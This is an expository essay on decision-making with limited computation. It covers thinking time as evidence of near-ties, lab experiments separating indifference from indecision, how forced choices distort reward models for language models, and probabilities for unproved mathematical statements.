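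A bounded-optimal program can include a plain time limit because the limit takes almost no computation to apply, even though it may stop some comparisons too early and others too late. A program's stopping at a bad moment therefore doesn't show that its designer should have chosen a different one.

But the designer still has to find the best program, and may have no practical way to do so. Russell and Subramanian prove that they can construct one for simple cases, such as a machine that sorts post before the next letter arrives, but they don't claim to know the best chess program. The regress returns if we ask how long the designer should search. It is less troublesome there because the designer can search without a deadline for each decision and spread the cost over every later use of the program. The standard also depends on the assumed environments, so a bounded-optimal program may do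 badly in a situation that its designer considered unlikely. (Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass take a different approach and make the cost of computation part of the agent's utility function.)

### How long language models reason

Researchers have recently applied these ideas to large language models, which often write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Longer chains, measured in short pieces of text called tokens, take more computation. De Sabbata and colleagues scored each chain by how much it raised the probability of the correct answer, minus a penalty for every token, and trained models on the chains that scored above average. With a model of 8 billion parameters, this cut the average length from 215 to 146 tokens, compared with a method that rewards only correct answers. Accuracy was about the same, at 63.5% against 61.9%. The scoring requires the correct answer, so it happens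 during training. In Russell and Subramanian's terms, the designers improve the program in advance, and the model doesn't calculate the value of each step as it reasons.

A model can also estimate during its reasoning whether more reasoning is worthwhile. In *Re-FORC*, Zabounidis, Golatkar and colleagues (2025) trained a small addition to existing models to predict how much the result would improve with more tokens. Stopping unpromising chains of reasoning early reduced computation by up to 26% compared with a fixed cutoff, at the same accuracy.

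Models do much worse when they have to divide their effort among several problems. In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave seven models exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions, with a single token budget for the whole exam, so working longer on one question left fewer tokens for the others. The models could see how many points each question was worth and could answer in any order.

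The models mostly worked through the questions in the order given. On the 20-question exams, the correlation between a question's position and the effort the models spent on it was −0.48, on a scale from −1 to 1, so they spent much less on later questions. When Fan and colleagues assigned points at random, the correlation between points and effort was only 0.11. The five smaller models did substantial work on about 8 of the 20 questions on average. When told to plan their effort, the models spread it more evenly but didn't favour the questions worth more points. The test covered five open-weight models and two preview versions of DeepSeek-V4, so other models may divide their effort better.

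## Can thinking time or choices reveal whether someone was undecided or indifferent?

Thinking time can show that two options were probably close, and some choices can show that a person was not indifferent. Without further assumptions, an observer can't tell from either whether the person had an unfinished comparison or a preference gap. The observer sees only which option the person picked, how long it took, and what the person did when other options were available.

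### Why a long delay suggests a near-tie

Many psychologists describe a choice between two options, A and B, as a drift-diffusion process. Noisy evidence arrives moment by moment, and a running total rises when the evidence favours A and falls when it favours B. The person picks A when the total reaches an upper boundary and B when it reaches a lower one. The total drifts faster when one option is much better, so easy choices are usually quick.

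In the simplest version the boundaries stay fixed. Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2018), in *Speed, Accuracy, and the Optimal Timing of Choices*, work out where they should be for an agent that pays a constant cost per unit of time and doesn't know how large the difference between the options is. The agent starts with a normal (bell-shaped) distribution over the possible differences. If the variance of that distribution is v₀ and the noise in the evidence has a variance of n per unit of time, then after time t the variance of the agent's belief is

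vₜ = 1 / (1/v₀ + t/n)

Let v₀ and n both be 1, and suppose the agent at first expects no difference. The variance after time t is then 1/(1 + t), and the agent's estimate of the difference is the running total divided by 1 + t. If the evidence is perfectly balanced, the total is 0 and so is the estimate:

| Time spent | Standard deviation of the difference | Expected loss from picking at random |
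|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 24 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| 99 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

An agent that picks at random takes the worse option half the time. When it does, it loses the difference in value between the options, which averages about 0.8 standard deviations, so its expected loss is about 0.4 standard deviations.

The standard deviation shrinks at this rate whatever the evidence is, but balanced evidence keeps the estimate at zero. If the total had reached 50 after 99 units of time, the agent would estimate the difference at 0.5, five standard deviations from zero, and would have had good reason to choose A much earlier.

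The expected loss is also the most the agent could expect to gain from further thinking, because learning exactly which option was better would only avoid that loss. After 99 units of balanced evidence, the agent has little reason to keep thinking. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that the estimated lead at which the agent should stop shrinks towards zero over time. If each unit of time reduces the agent's payoff by 0.001, their approximation for long delays puts this lead at about 0.025 after 99 units and 0.006 after 199.

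An observer who knows these figures can use a delay to infer how close the options are. If the agent still hasn't chosen after 99 units, its estimate must be within about 0.025 of zero, and the options very probably differ by less than 0.25. Before the agent started thinking, the chance of a difference larger than 0.25 was about 80%. A timeout after 99 units is strong evidence of a near-tie, though not of an exact tie. A timeout after one unit would be much weaker evidence, because the standard deviation would only have fallen to 0.71.

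The model also predicts that slow choices are correct less often, even though a slow agent has more information. An agent that stops early has usually received strong evidence, and strong evidence is more common when the options differ a lot. Fudenberg and colleagues show that across many choices this effect outweighs the benefit of extra information, as long as the agent's initial beliefs match the problems it faces. *Dynamically Aggregating Diverse Information* (2019) extends the result to an agent that is more uncertain about one option than the other and begins by learning only about that one.

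### When a long delay is not evidence of closeness

The inference fails if the agent already knows how large the difference is. Suppose a contestant must choose between two boxes and knows that one holds £100 and the other nothing. If the clues are balanced, each box is equally likely to hold the money, and a random pick wins £50 less on average than the right box would. The difference between the boxes is still £100 however long the contestant hesitates. Fudenberg and colleagues explain that such an agent treats balanced evidence as noise and is back where it started, so its boundaries should stay fixed.

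A long delay also gives no information about how close two options are in value if the computation produces its answer only at the end. Suppose A pays £10 if the ten-thousandth digit of π is even, and B pays £10 if it is odd. If a program uses a method with no partial results, then after an hour of unfinished computing both bets are still equally likely to win given what it has computed, even though one pays £10 more than the other. The procedure that narrows ranges for A and B does produce useful partial results, because ranges that still overlap limit how much the options can differ.

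Delays are hard to compare across different kinds of choice. Fudenberg and colleagues expect someone to spend longer choosing between two houses than between two lunches, even if the difference in utility is the same, because houses vary more in value and the person starts out more uncertain. People can also take longer to decide when the evidence is noisier or when they find taking time less burdensome. Their model predicts that one person's quicker choices will be correct more often than that person's slower ones. On some reasoning tests, however, people who answer quickly are correct less often than people who answer slowly. The model can explain this if the quick respondents find thinking more burdensome.

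A quick choice can also reflect either indifference or a clear preference. Someone choosing between two identical £10 notes and someone choosing between £10 and £20 may both answer immediately. Repeating the offer helps to distinguish the two cases, because the first person may take either note, while the second will keep taking £20.

### Tests of the timing model

In *Testing Optimal Timing in Value-Linked Decision Making*, Bhui (2019) tested the model with moving dots on a screen. Some dots moved left, some right, and the rest at random. Participants chose a direction and earned 2 cents for every 10 dots that had moved that way, or 4 cents in the second half of the experiment. They knew that the number of dots in each direction was drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 7. The two directions therefore differed by about 8 dots on average, so a wrong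 choice typically cost between 1 and 4 cents.

Bhui analysed 23 students who each made 200 choices. They took about 4 seconds per choice and picked the better direction roughly two thirds of the time. For most of them, a model with shrinking boundaries fitted better than one with fixed boundaries. Both models matched the average times and accuracy, but the fixed-boundary model predicted more very long decisions than the students made. The students seem to have cut such decisions short, as the theory recommends.

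Bhui's result may not hold more widely, because the students he tested at the California Institute of Technology had strong quantitative backgrounds and he compared only models with few adjustable parameters. In his doctoral thesis, he also found significant departures from optimal thinking time. *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (2022) provides some support from outside the laboratory, reporting that the timing of chess players' moves is consistent with a model in which they don't know how much the moves differ in value.

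Oud and colleagues (2016), in *Irrational time allocation in decision-making*, found by contrast that people spent too long on choices where the two options were close in value. The experiments gave participants a reason to spend more time on choices where one option was worth much more than the other, but they didn't respond to this incentive. They divided their time better when the experimenters cut them off after they had taken too long over a decision.

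In the model of Fudenberg and colleagues, even the ideal agent tends to take longest over near-ties, because it can't recognise one until it has gathered evidence. Long delays on near-ties are therefore not enough to show that people waste time. The cutoff is better evidence of a mistake, because a time limit can't improve the performance of someone who already stops at the best moment. A person can also set a cutoff without knowing anything about the options, because a long delay is a sign that they are close.

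These results don't necessarily conflict with Bhui's. People may lower their standard of evidence as time passes, but too slowly. They also respond to some incentives to decide quickly. When Hausfeld and Resnjanskij (2017) raised the value of what people could do instead of deciding, errors became more likely, as one would expect if people were rationally accepting a worse decision to save time. However, Hausfeld and Resnjanskij acknowledge that their model appears to conflict with earlier findings that people take longer to choose between nearly equal lotteries.

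Time limits can also change what people compare. *The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics* describes a study by Lindner and Rose in which time pressure reduced present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to immediate rewards. People in a hurry paid more attention to the size of a payment and less to its date. In *Please Take a Minute* (Kessler, Kivimaki and colleagues, 2023), people making choices that affected others cared more about the total benefit to everyone as they deliberated over a minute. So a quick choice doesn't always mean that someone has finished comparing the options.

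### Choices from several menus

In 2006 the economists Kfir Eliaz and Efe Ok proposed a way to tell indifference from indecisiveness by looking at choices from several menus, or sets of available options. They assume that a person is willing to choose any option that nothing else on the menu beats. Someone who finds A and B equally good will accept either, and so will someone with a preference gap between them. Their choices differ when the menu includes B⁺, the slightly improved version of B:

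| Menu | Acceptable choices if A and B are equal | Acceptable choices if A can't be ranked against B or B⁺ |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A or B | A or B |
| A and B⁺ | B⁺ | A or B⁺ |
| A, B and B⁺ | B⁺ | A or B⁺ |

With all three options available, the person with the gap rejects B because B⁺ is better, but still accepts A. The standard theory of choice forbids this. Under that theory, someone who is willing to choose either A or B from one menu, and accepts A from a larger menu containing both, must also accept B. Eliaz and Ok replace this rule with a weaker one, under which the person must accept an option if their other choices show that none of the accepted options is better.

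This is the small-improvement test applied to choices, and here too an unfinished comparison can look like a gap. Suppose an agent accepts every option it hasn't found to be worse than another. If it runs out of time comparing A with B and with B⁺, it makes exactly the choices in the last column, even if A and B are equal.

The method also needs a suitable third option. Someone who can't rank any of the available options against each other will accept all of them from every menu, just like someone who finds them all equally good. In most experiments, an observer also sees only one choice from each menu, and as Savage recognised, that choice need not show a preference.

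### Paying to postpone a choice

In a 2006 experiment, Eric Danan and Anthony Ziegelmeyer let people postpone a choice between risky options at a small cost. Someone who knows which option is better, or knows that they are equal, gains nothing by waiting and should choose immediately to save the money. Danan and Ziegelmeyer concluded from the decisions to postpone that people's preferences were significantly incomplete.

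Paying to wait is good evidence that a person has neither a settled preference nor a known tie. It is weaker evidence of a gap in their preferences, because someone with an unfinished comparison may expect to complete it before choosing. People may also pay to wait because they expect new information or want to avoid an unpleasant decision.

In *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022) report two experiments at the University of St Andrews. Both used all 26 menus of two or more headsets that can be made from five headsets of similar price but different features. One group had to choose a headset from every menu, while the other could instead select "I'm not choosing now".

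At the end, the researchers drew one menu at random for each subject and asked for a final choice from it. One subject in four won that headset. Winners who had deferred at that menu paid a small fee, and winners who changed an earlier choice paid a larger one:

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Starting cash | £7 | £8 |
| Fee for having deferred | £1 | £0.50 |
| Fee for changing a choice | £4 | £6 |
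| Could subjects try the headsets before the final choice? | Yes | No |

Suppose a subject would pay the larger fee whenever she changed her mind. Deferring is then worthwhile if she thinks her chance of changing her mind is more than 1 in 4 in the first experiment, or more than 1 in 12 in the second. Subjects in the first experiment may have deferred because they wanted to try the headsets. The second experiment removed that reason, but a subject who expected to think more about the same information still had a reason to defer.

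Subjects who could defer were generally more consistent in the choices they did make. Most of those who deferred departed from standard theory more by deferring than by contradicting themselves. For most of them, the best explanation was dominant choice, a rule that Georgios Gerasimou, one of the researchers, had proposed earlier. Under this rule, a person chooses an option only if it is at least as good as everything else on the menu, and otherwise defers.

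Someone who skips some menus has fewer opportunities to contradict herself, so a comparison of the two groups has to allow for this. The problem doesn't arise when comparing only subjects who had to choose every time. Among them, those who scored as indecisive on a personality questionnaire were more likely to make inconsistent choices, which supports the idea that forcing undecided people to choose makes their choices less consistent.

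Costa-Gomes and colleagues also found some evidence that subjects in the forced group became more consistent during the experiment, although they received no new information. If these subjects were learning what they preferred, at least some of their indecision came from unfinished comparisons, since more thinking can't fill a true gap in preferences. They may instead have settled on a simple rule or remembered their earlier answers. Costa-Gomes and colleagues accept that deferral alone can't identify incomplete preferences. In the second experiment, deferring at one menu cost only about half a penny on average, because subjects paid the fee only if they won and the researchers drew that menu, so a mild wish to avoid thinking might be enough to make someone defer.

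People will also pay to let chance decide. In *Indifference or indecisiveness* (Qiu and Ong, 2017), subjects either chose one of two options or set the probability of receiving each. The vast majority randomised at least sometimes, took longer when they did, and paid more for the opportunity when they felt more indecisive. Someone who knows that two options are equal has no reason to pay for a coin toss, so these subjects were not simply indifferent.

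But they may not have had a gap in their preferences either. Costa-Gomes and colleagues report that Agranov and Ortoleva found a similar taste for randomising in choices between lotteries and pointed out that people with complete preferences might have it too. Expected utility theory implies that a mixture of two options can't be better than both, but other theories allow someone to prefer the mixture, much as an investor may prefer a mix of two shares to either share alone.

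### Letting people choose more than one option

Gerasimou (2021), in *Towards Eliciting Weak or Incomplete Preferences in the Lab*, let 282 subjects select several options from a menu. The 50 menus were made from six pairs of £10 gift cards. A subject who selected every pair on a menu would receive one of them at random. A subject who selected only some could later pick one of these for free, but had to pay to switch to a pair she hadn't selected. Indifferent subjects therefore had no reason to hide their indifference, while anyone who thought one pair was worse than another risked receiving the worse pair if she selected everything. Some subjects could also defer the choice for a smaller fee.

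An observer can use this information to separate indifference from indecisiveness, but the method depends on the rule the subject follows. Under dominant choice, someone who finds A and B equal selects both, and someone who can't rank them defers. Under undominated choice, the rule studied by Eliaz and Ok, both people select both options, so the observer has to look at other menus to tell them apart.

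Gerasimou looked for the rule and preferences that came closest to each subject's choices. Standard utility maximisation best matched 35% of subjects, and one of the two rules with incomplete preferences best matched another 21%. None of the three rules fit the remaining 44% well, though Gerasimou attributes the behaviour of some of them (10% of all subjects) to accepting options that were good enough or to a preference for randomising.

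Among the 56% who did fit, 72% were indifferent between at least one pair of different options. Nearly two thirds of the subjects with incomplete preferences showed both indifference and indecisiveness, and the models could separate the two. This is the most direct evidence in these experiments that the same person can treat some pairs as equal and others as unranked.

The result still depends on the choice rules the observer assumes. Gerasimou notes that a subject who can't compare any of the options on a menu may select them all and let one be picked at random instead of paying to defer. If the observer assumes dominant choice, this subject will look indifferent. The models also hold preferences fixed throughout the experiment, but a person still working out a comparison may change her answer when she finishes.

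Gerasimou found that subjects with longer average response times were less consistent, and that subjects who could defer were again more consistent than those who couldn't. The first result fits the idea that people with clear preferences choose quickly and repeat their choices. But it comes from comparing different people, who may also differ in how carefully they read each menu or how much they value their time.

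### Forced choices as noisy data

If people can't report that they are undecided, their indecision may look like irrationality. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon prove a version of this claim in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025). A person who must choose between incomparable options, and picks at random each time, will sometimes reverse her earlier choice. An observer who assumes her preferences are complete will conclude that she knows what she wants but makes mistakes.

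Benavoli and colleagues apply this to the training of large language models. Developers often show people two answers from a model and ask which is better. They use these judgments to train a reward model, a program that predicts which answers people will prefer, and use its scores to adjust the language model. In the usual procedure, people must pick one answer and can't report that they are unable to choose.

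A small example shows how this can distort the scores. Suppose people can't rank answer A against B or B⁺ and pick at random, but they choose B⁺ over B 90% of the time. A common type of reward model gives each answer a score and assumes that the probability of choosing one answer over another depends only on the difference between their scores, according to the formula

P(X chosen over Y) = 1 / (1 + e^(score of Y − score of X))

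The two even splits require all three answers to have equal scores, which contradicts the 90% preference for B⁺, just as recording timeouts as ties leads to a contradiction. If the data contain equally many comparisons of each pair, the best-fitting scores are a compromise:

| Pair | Actual choices | Prediction of the best-fitting scores |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 50% | 64% |
| B⁺ over A | 50% | 64% |
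| B⁺ over B | 90% | 76% |

The reward model would rank A between B⁺ and B, though nobody expressed either preference, and it would underestimate the strength of the one preference people did have. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind would not help, because the scores cannot represent an unranked pair.

An even split doesn't prove that people found the answers incomparable. They might have found them equally good or stopped reading before comparing them, or some might have strongly preferred one answer while others strongly preferred the other. Asking the same person again distinguishes disagreement between people from indecision within one person, but it doesn't show whether that person found the answers equally good, found them incomparable or hadn't finished comparing them.

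Undecided people may also follow a rule instead of choosing at random. Someone who takes the shorter answer whenever she can't decide will make consistent choices, and the reward model will learn that she prefers short answers. An "I can't choose" button would let her report her indecision instead, but people might press it to save effort, as participants may have done by deferring in the headset experiments. The button would also need to distinguish people who want more time from people who have finished comparing the answers and still can't rank them.

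## Can a best estimate stand in for the missing answer?

An agent can often use a best estimate in place of the missing answer when it has to choose, but not when it has to report what it has found. To form the estimate, the agent assigns probabilities to the possible results of the unfinished calculation, as it would to tomorrow's weather. It then has an expected utility for every option at every moment, including when its time runs out.

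### Probabilities for arithmetic

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes two reasons for not knowing what a computer will output. Its input may depend on a coin toss that we didn't see, and we can't work out how the coin landed by thinking. Or the computer may be checking whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, in which case we could work out the answer by thinking alone but haven't yet done so.

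Ordinary probability theory deals only with the first kind of uncertainty. One of its axioms, as stated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*, gives every logical truth a probability of 1. I. J. Good recognised the difficulty by 1950 and later wrote of "dynamic probabilities", which change as a person thinks, without new evidence. Hacking's 1967 reply to Savage relaxed the rules in a similar way. Under the usual rules, if one statement implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. On Hacking's view, this requirement applies only once a person knows about the implication.

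Such a probability can change, as it does for 82,717, the number in the earlier offer of £100 for its prime factors. The share of primes among numbers near n is about 1/ln n, which here is 9%. Each time the agent finds that a prime p does not divide 82,717, it can rule out the nearby multiples of p, none of which are prime. The share of primes among the remaining numbers therefore rises by a factor of p/(p − 1).

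| What the agent has found | Estimated probability that 82,717 is prime |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 9% |
| 2 and 5 don't divide it | 22% |
| 3 doesn't either | 33% |
| Nor do 7, 11 and 13 | 46% |
| Nor does any other prime up to 179 | Over 80% |
| 181 divides it | 0% |

The agent makes no mistake in reaching 80%, because over 80% of the nearby numbers that pass the same checks are prime. Its estimate describes that class of numbers, but 82,717 itself is composite. MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, argues that we therefore can't judge estimates on a single mathematical question, since the best possible estimate is the true answer. We have to judge a method of estimating by how well it does on many questions.

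Even then, the result depends on how we choose the questions. Suppose we score each estimate by its squared distance from the truth, which is 1 or 0, so lower scores are better. An estimate of 1/2 always scores 0.25, and any other estimate scores worse if it is on the wrong side of 1/2. MacFie concludes that if we judge methods by their worst case, answering 1/2 every time is best unless the agent can solve the problem exactly. An estimate of 1/2 may therefore mean either that half of the similar cases are true or that the agent hasn't started working on the problem.

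### Choosing a program

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass build this kind of uncertainty into decision theory. In the framework that Halpern and Pass (2011), in *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, set out, the agent chooses a program, and the program chooses the action. The agent picks the program with the highest expected utility:

EU(M) = the sum, over all states s and inputs t, of Pr(s, t) × u(s, t, output of M, complexity of M)

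Complexity can be running time, memory or anything else about the program that matters to the agent.

Halpern and Pass, like Lipman, represent uncertainty about mathematics with "impossible" states, such as one in which a prime number is composite or a slow program finishes quickly. The agent assigns probabilities to these states as it would to different kinds of weather.

In one version of their main example, the agent has to say whether a number below 2⁴⁰ is prime. A correct answer is worth 10 and passing is worth 1, but the agent loses 10 if its program takes more than 2²⁰ steps. Suppose the agent is sure that a program is always correct and thinks there is a 2/3 chance that it will finish in time. Running the program is worth 2/3 × 10 + 1/3 × (10 − 10) ≈ 6.7, which is better than passing. If the chance of finishing in time were below 1 in 10, passing would be better.

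It also matters whether the agent chooses its program before or after seeing the number. If it chooses afterwards, it can pick a program that instantly outputs "prime" or one that instantly outputs "composite". One of these is correct, and the agent's only problem is that it doesn't know which. This is another form of MacFie's difficulty about single questions.

Halpern and Pass use the framework to explain why older Harvard professors switched to new health plans much less often than new professors chose them. Someone who is fairly happy with her present plan may rationally decide that analysing the others would take too much effort. She then keeps her plan without having found out whether it is the best one, so her comparison remains unfinished.

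### When is it rational to pass?

In the simpler version of the example, a correct answer wins $1,000, a wrong answer loses $1,000, and passing earns $1. Halpern and Pass say many people would clearly choose to pass unless the number is simple.

If the agent's answer has a probability p of being right, it earns on average

1,000p − 1,000(1 − p) = 2,000p − 1,000

dollars. This is less than $1 only if p is below 0.5005. Passing is therefore better for an agent that cares only about average winnings only if its best guess is almost no better than a coin toss.

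A random number near 2⁴⁰ has only about a 3.6% chance of being prime, so an agent that says "composite" without any calculation is right 96.4% of the time and earns about $928 on average. An agent that put the probability of a prime at 50% merely because it had no answer would pass and earn about $927 less on average.

Passing becomes rational only with some further assumption. In a later example, Halpern and Pass suppose that primes and composites are equally likely, but this isn't enough. If the number ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9, the probability that it is prime rises from 50% to about 73%, and answering "prime" earns about $450 on average. If it ends in any other digit, it is certainly composite. The person setting the questions must choose primes and composites that the agent can't tell apart with quick checks, for instance by tossing a coin to decide between a large prime and a product of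 two large primes. Guessing then earns nothing on average, so the agent should take the dollar.

A strong dislike of losing could also justify passing, but with a random number near 2⁴⁰, losing $1,000 would have to be about 27 times as bad for the agent as winning $1,000 is good.

The agent doesn't know whether the number is prime in either case, but how much it would gain by learning the answer differs greatly. Learning the answer would raise its average winnings by $72, from $928 to $1,000, if the number is random, and by $999, from $1 to $1,000, if the questioner has chosen numbers that defeat quick checks.

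### Prices for unproved statements

Halpern and Pass take the agent's probabilities for mathematical statements as given. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a program that produces such probabilities and improves them over time. Each day, the program sets a price for every statement, as if in a market where a share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The price is the statement's probability, so a price of 40 cents for "the ten-thousandth digit of π is even" means a probability of 40%.

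Traders then try to make money from these prices. Suppose a statement costs 40 cents, while the claim that its negation is false costs 55 cents. The two are equivalent, so a trader can buy the first, sell the second, and keep 15 cents whether or not the statement is true. If the market kept offering such prices, the trader's profits would grow without limit.

Garrabrant and colleagues call a program a logical inductor if no trader with an efficient strategy can exploit its prices in this way, making unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. A strategy is efficient if the time the trader needs to work out its trades on day n grows no faster than some power of n. A slow process publishes proved theorems, which both the traders and the program can use. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist and can be computed.

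Several useful properties follow from this condition. If no efficient method can predict the digits of π, a logical inductor learns to assign a probability of about 10% to "the nth digit is a 7" for large n. It also learns which statements exclude each other, often long before anyone can prove or refute them. Over time, its probabilities approach ones that obey all the usual laws of probability.

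A logical inductor could therefore assign a probability to "A is better than B" by any deadline. But even unlimited time won't always settle the comparison. In the halting example, A and B are equal if a program P never halts. If P never halts but no proof of this exists, the options are tied, but the probability the inductor assigns to "A and B are equal" approaches a number strictly between 0 and 1.

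Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm uses its resources inefficiently, may approach the right probabilities very slowly, and doesn't choose which questions to work on.

### Learning which promises to trust

An agent has to make choices as well as assign probabilities. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) begins with an agent that must choose between a sure payment of 0.6 and a payment equal to the 10¹⁰⁰-th binary digit of π. Under the standard theory, the agent should take the digit if it is 1 and the sure payment otherwise, but probably nobody can compute the digit. Most people would take the 0.6, and Oesterheld and colleagues want a theory that explains why this is rational.

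Their agent faces an endless series of decisions. In each round it chooses an option, estimates the reward it will get, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. It also considers a set of hypotheses. Each hypothesis recommends an option in every round and promises a reward for taking it. The agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions:

- **No overestimation.** Add up the agent's estimate minus its actual reward over the first T rounds, and divide by T. As T grows, this average must end up at or below zero, or come as close to zero as anyone likes.
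- **Coverage.** The agent rejects a hypothesis in any round where the hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate. For each hypothesis, the agent must either reject it in only finitely many rounds, or have test results that justify rejecting it. A test is a round in which the agent takes the recommended option. The total of rewards minus promises over the tests so far must fall without limit as the rejections continue.

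Suppose that in every round an agent can either choose an option whose reward depends on a new digit of π or take a sure reward of 0.6. One hypothesis is that the agent should take the sure reward and will get 0.6 by doing so. No test can discredit this hypothesis, because the sure reward is always 0.6, so from some round onwards the agent's estimate of its reward must be at least 0.6. The agent must not overestimate, so its average reward must also be at least 0.6 in the long run. If it can't predict the digits, the option that depends on them earns only 0.5 on average, so the agent must take the sure reward in nearly every round.

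Another hypothesis recommends the digit and promises 0.9. It falls short by 0.4 on average in each test, so the agent can keep rejecting the hypothesis as long as it still tests it occasionally. If the sure payment were only 0.3, a hypothesis that recommended the digit and promised 0.49 would exceed its promise on average. The agent would then have to raise its estimate to at least 0.49 and take the digit in nearly every round.

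Oesterheld and colleagues also show how to build such an agent, using an auction. The hypotheses bid for control of each decision with a limited supply of money. The winner pays what it promised and receives the actual reward, so a hypothesis that promises too much runs out of money. Small allowances, which shrink over time, let even poor hypotheses win occasionally, so the agent keeps testing them. (The theory also covers options whose payoffs depend on the agent's own choice, which Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe as a separate difficulty.)

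### A tie between estimates

If the sure payment is lowered from 0.6 to 0.5 and the agent can't predict the digit, it estimates both options at 0.5. The theory allows it to choose either, because both earn 0.5 on average. If the sure payment rises to 0.51, the agent has to take it in nearly every round.

The agent is indifferent by the small-improvement test, because it accepts either option at first and then chooses whichever one gets a tiny bonus. But the digit is worth either 0 or 1, so it can't be exactly as good as a sure 0.5.

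An agent that knew the digit would take the digit if it were 1 and the sure 0.5 if it were 0, for an average of 0.75. Without knowing the digit, the agent gets 0.5 on average, so computing it is worth 0.25, before subtracting anything for the computing itself. If the agent instead knew that both options were worth exactly 0.5, further computing would be worth nothing.

| Sure payment | Agent's choice without computing | Value of knowing the digit |
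|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | The digit | 0.15 |
| 0.50 | Either | 0.25 |
| 0.51 | The sure payment | 0.245 |
| 0.60 | The sure payment | 0.20 |
| 0.90 | The sure payment | 0.05 |

Knowing the digit is most useful when the two estimates are equal, but a program that treated equal estimates as a tie would stop computing then.

A bet that pays 1 if a fair coin lands heads also has an expected utility of 0.5. In the standard theory, this bet really is tied with the sure 0.5, because that figure is exact and the agent has no more arithmetic to do. The agent might pay to look at the coin before choosing, but it can't improve its choice just by thinking, as it can with the digit.

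So the agent needs to store, besides an estimate, at least whether the calculation is finished and how far the result could still move. It also needs to know how different estimates depend on each other. Suppose one ticket pays 1 if a certain binary digit of π is 1, and another pays 1 if the same digit is 0. The agent estimates each ticket at 0.5 but knows that together they will pay exactly 1. If the tickets were on two different digits, the estimates would be the same, but the total could be 0, 1 or 2.

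The earlier program made a similar mistake when it reported a tie because A and B had the same midpoint. Midpoints may be a sensible way to choose under a deadline, and they correctly rank B⁺ above B. But they don't show that the agent is certain how B⁺ compares with B and still uncertain how A compares with B.

A computation can also come much closer to its answer without changing the estimate. In another example from Halpern and Pass, a safe contains a secret number between 1 and 1,000, and learning the number is worth $1,000,000. The safe's combination has 40 binary digits, and the agent has time to try 2²⁰ combinations. The agent's chance of opening the safe is about one in a million, so trying is worth about 95 cents on average.

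Suppose the agent now learns the first 20 digits of the combination. It still gives each possible secret a probability of 1 in 1,000, so by the usual measure it has learned nothing about the secret. But only 2²⁰ combinations remain, and it can try them all. The information is therefore worth almost the full $1,000,000 to the agent, and Halpern and Pass call this gain the value of computational information.

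### The same loss in a model of costly choice

Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, represent limited computation without modelling the agent's estimates. Their agent starts with a probability of choosing each option, and computation shifts probability towards the better options. They compare this to a piston pushing a gas molecule into one part of a box, which takes more work the smaller that part is.

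From a few assumptions, such as that the costs of successive steps add up, they derive a logarithmic cost for narrowing the possibilities. An agent that weighs this cost against expected utility chooses option x with probability

P(x) = P₀(x) × e^(β × U(x)) / Z

where P₀(x) is the probability before any computation, U(x) is the option's utility, and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The parameter β measures the agent's resources. As β grows, the agent becomes almost certain to choose the best option. At β = 0 it can't compute at all, and it chooses according to its starting probabilities. If those are equal, the formula becomes the logit rule, as *A maximum entropy model of bounded rational decision-making with prior beliefs* (2021) points out. The reward models in the previous section use a formula of the same form.

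Suppose the agent starts with a 50% chance of choosing each of two options. In one problem A is worth 10 and B is worth 0, while in the other both are worth 5. The table gives the agent's chance of choosing A and its expected utility after subtracting the information cost:

| β | A worth 10, B worth 0 | Both worth 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50%, worth 5.00 | 50%, worth 5.00 |
| 0.1 | 73%, worth 6.20 | 50%, worth 5.00 |
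| 0.5 | 99%, worth 8.63 | 50%, worth 5.00 |
| Unlimited | 100%, worth 10.00 | 50%, worth 5.00 |

With no computation, the agent gets the same results in both problems. It chooses A half the time and its choice is worth 5 on average, even though A is better by 10 in one of them. Unequal starting probabilities don't help distinguish the problems, because an agent that starts with an 80% chance of choosing A will choose it 80% of the time both when it can't compute and when the options are equally good.

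The difference shows only when β changes. Extra resources improve the first choice by up to 5 but don't improve the second, just as knowing the digit was worth 0.25 and knowing more about a true tie was worth nothing. Ortega and Braun's model is meant to describe how limits on computation affect behaviour, and it can do this without specifying what the agent has found out. But we can't infer what the agent knows from its choice probabilities alone.

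### Are time-limited estimates really probabilities?

The mathematician Andrew Critch and the computer scientist David Krueger doubt that such estimates are probabilities in the usual sense. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), they point out that obeying the laws of probability takes computation. Two equivalent statements must have the same probability, but an agent may need a long proof to discover that they are equivalent.

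For example, by Wilson's theorem, a whole number n greater than 1 is prime if and only if it divides (n − 1)! + 1. Suppose an agent that doesn't know the theorem has found no factors of 82,717 from 2 to 13, and puts the probability that the number is prime at 46%. Asked whether 82,717 divides 82,716! + 1, it may reason that every remainder is equally likely and answer 1 in 82,717. It would then accept some bets on the first statement that it would refuse on the second, though one is true exactly when the other is.

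Someone with more knowledge can also take the agent's money. If the agent will pay 46 pence for a ticket that returns £1 if 82,717 is prime, anyone who knows that 181 × 457 = 82,717 can sell it the ticket at no risk. Probability theorists normally treat such a sure loss as a sign of irrationality. But as the philosopher Ellery Eells observed in 1990, an agent can avoid all such losses only if it is logically omniscient. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore use a weaker standard, under which an efficient trader can win some money from a logical inductor but not an unlimited amount.

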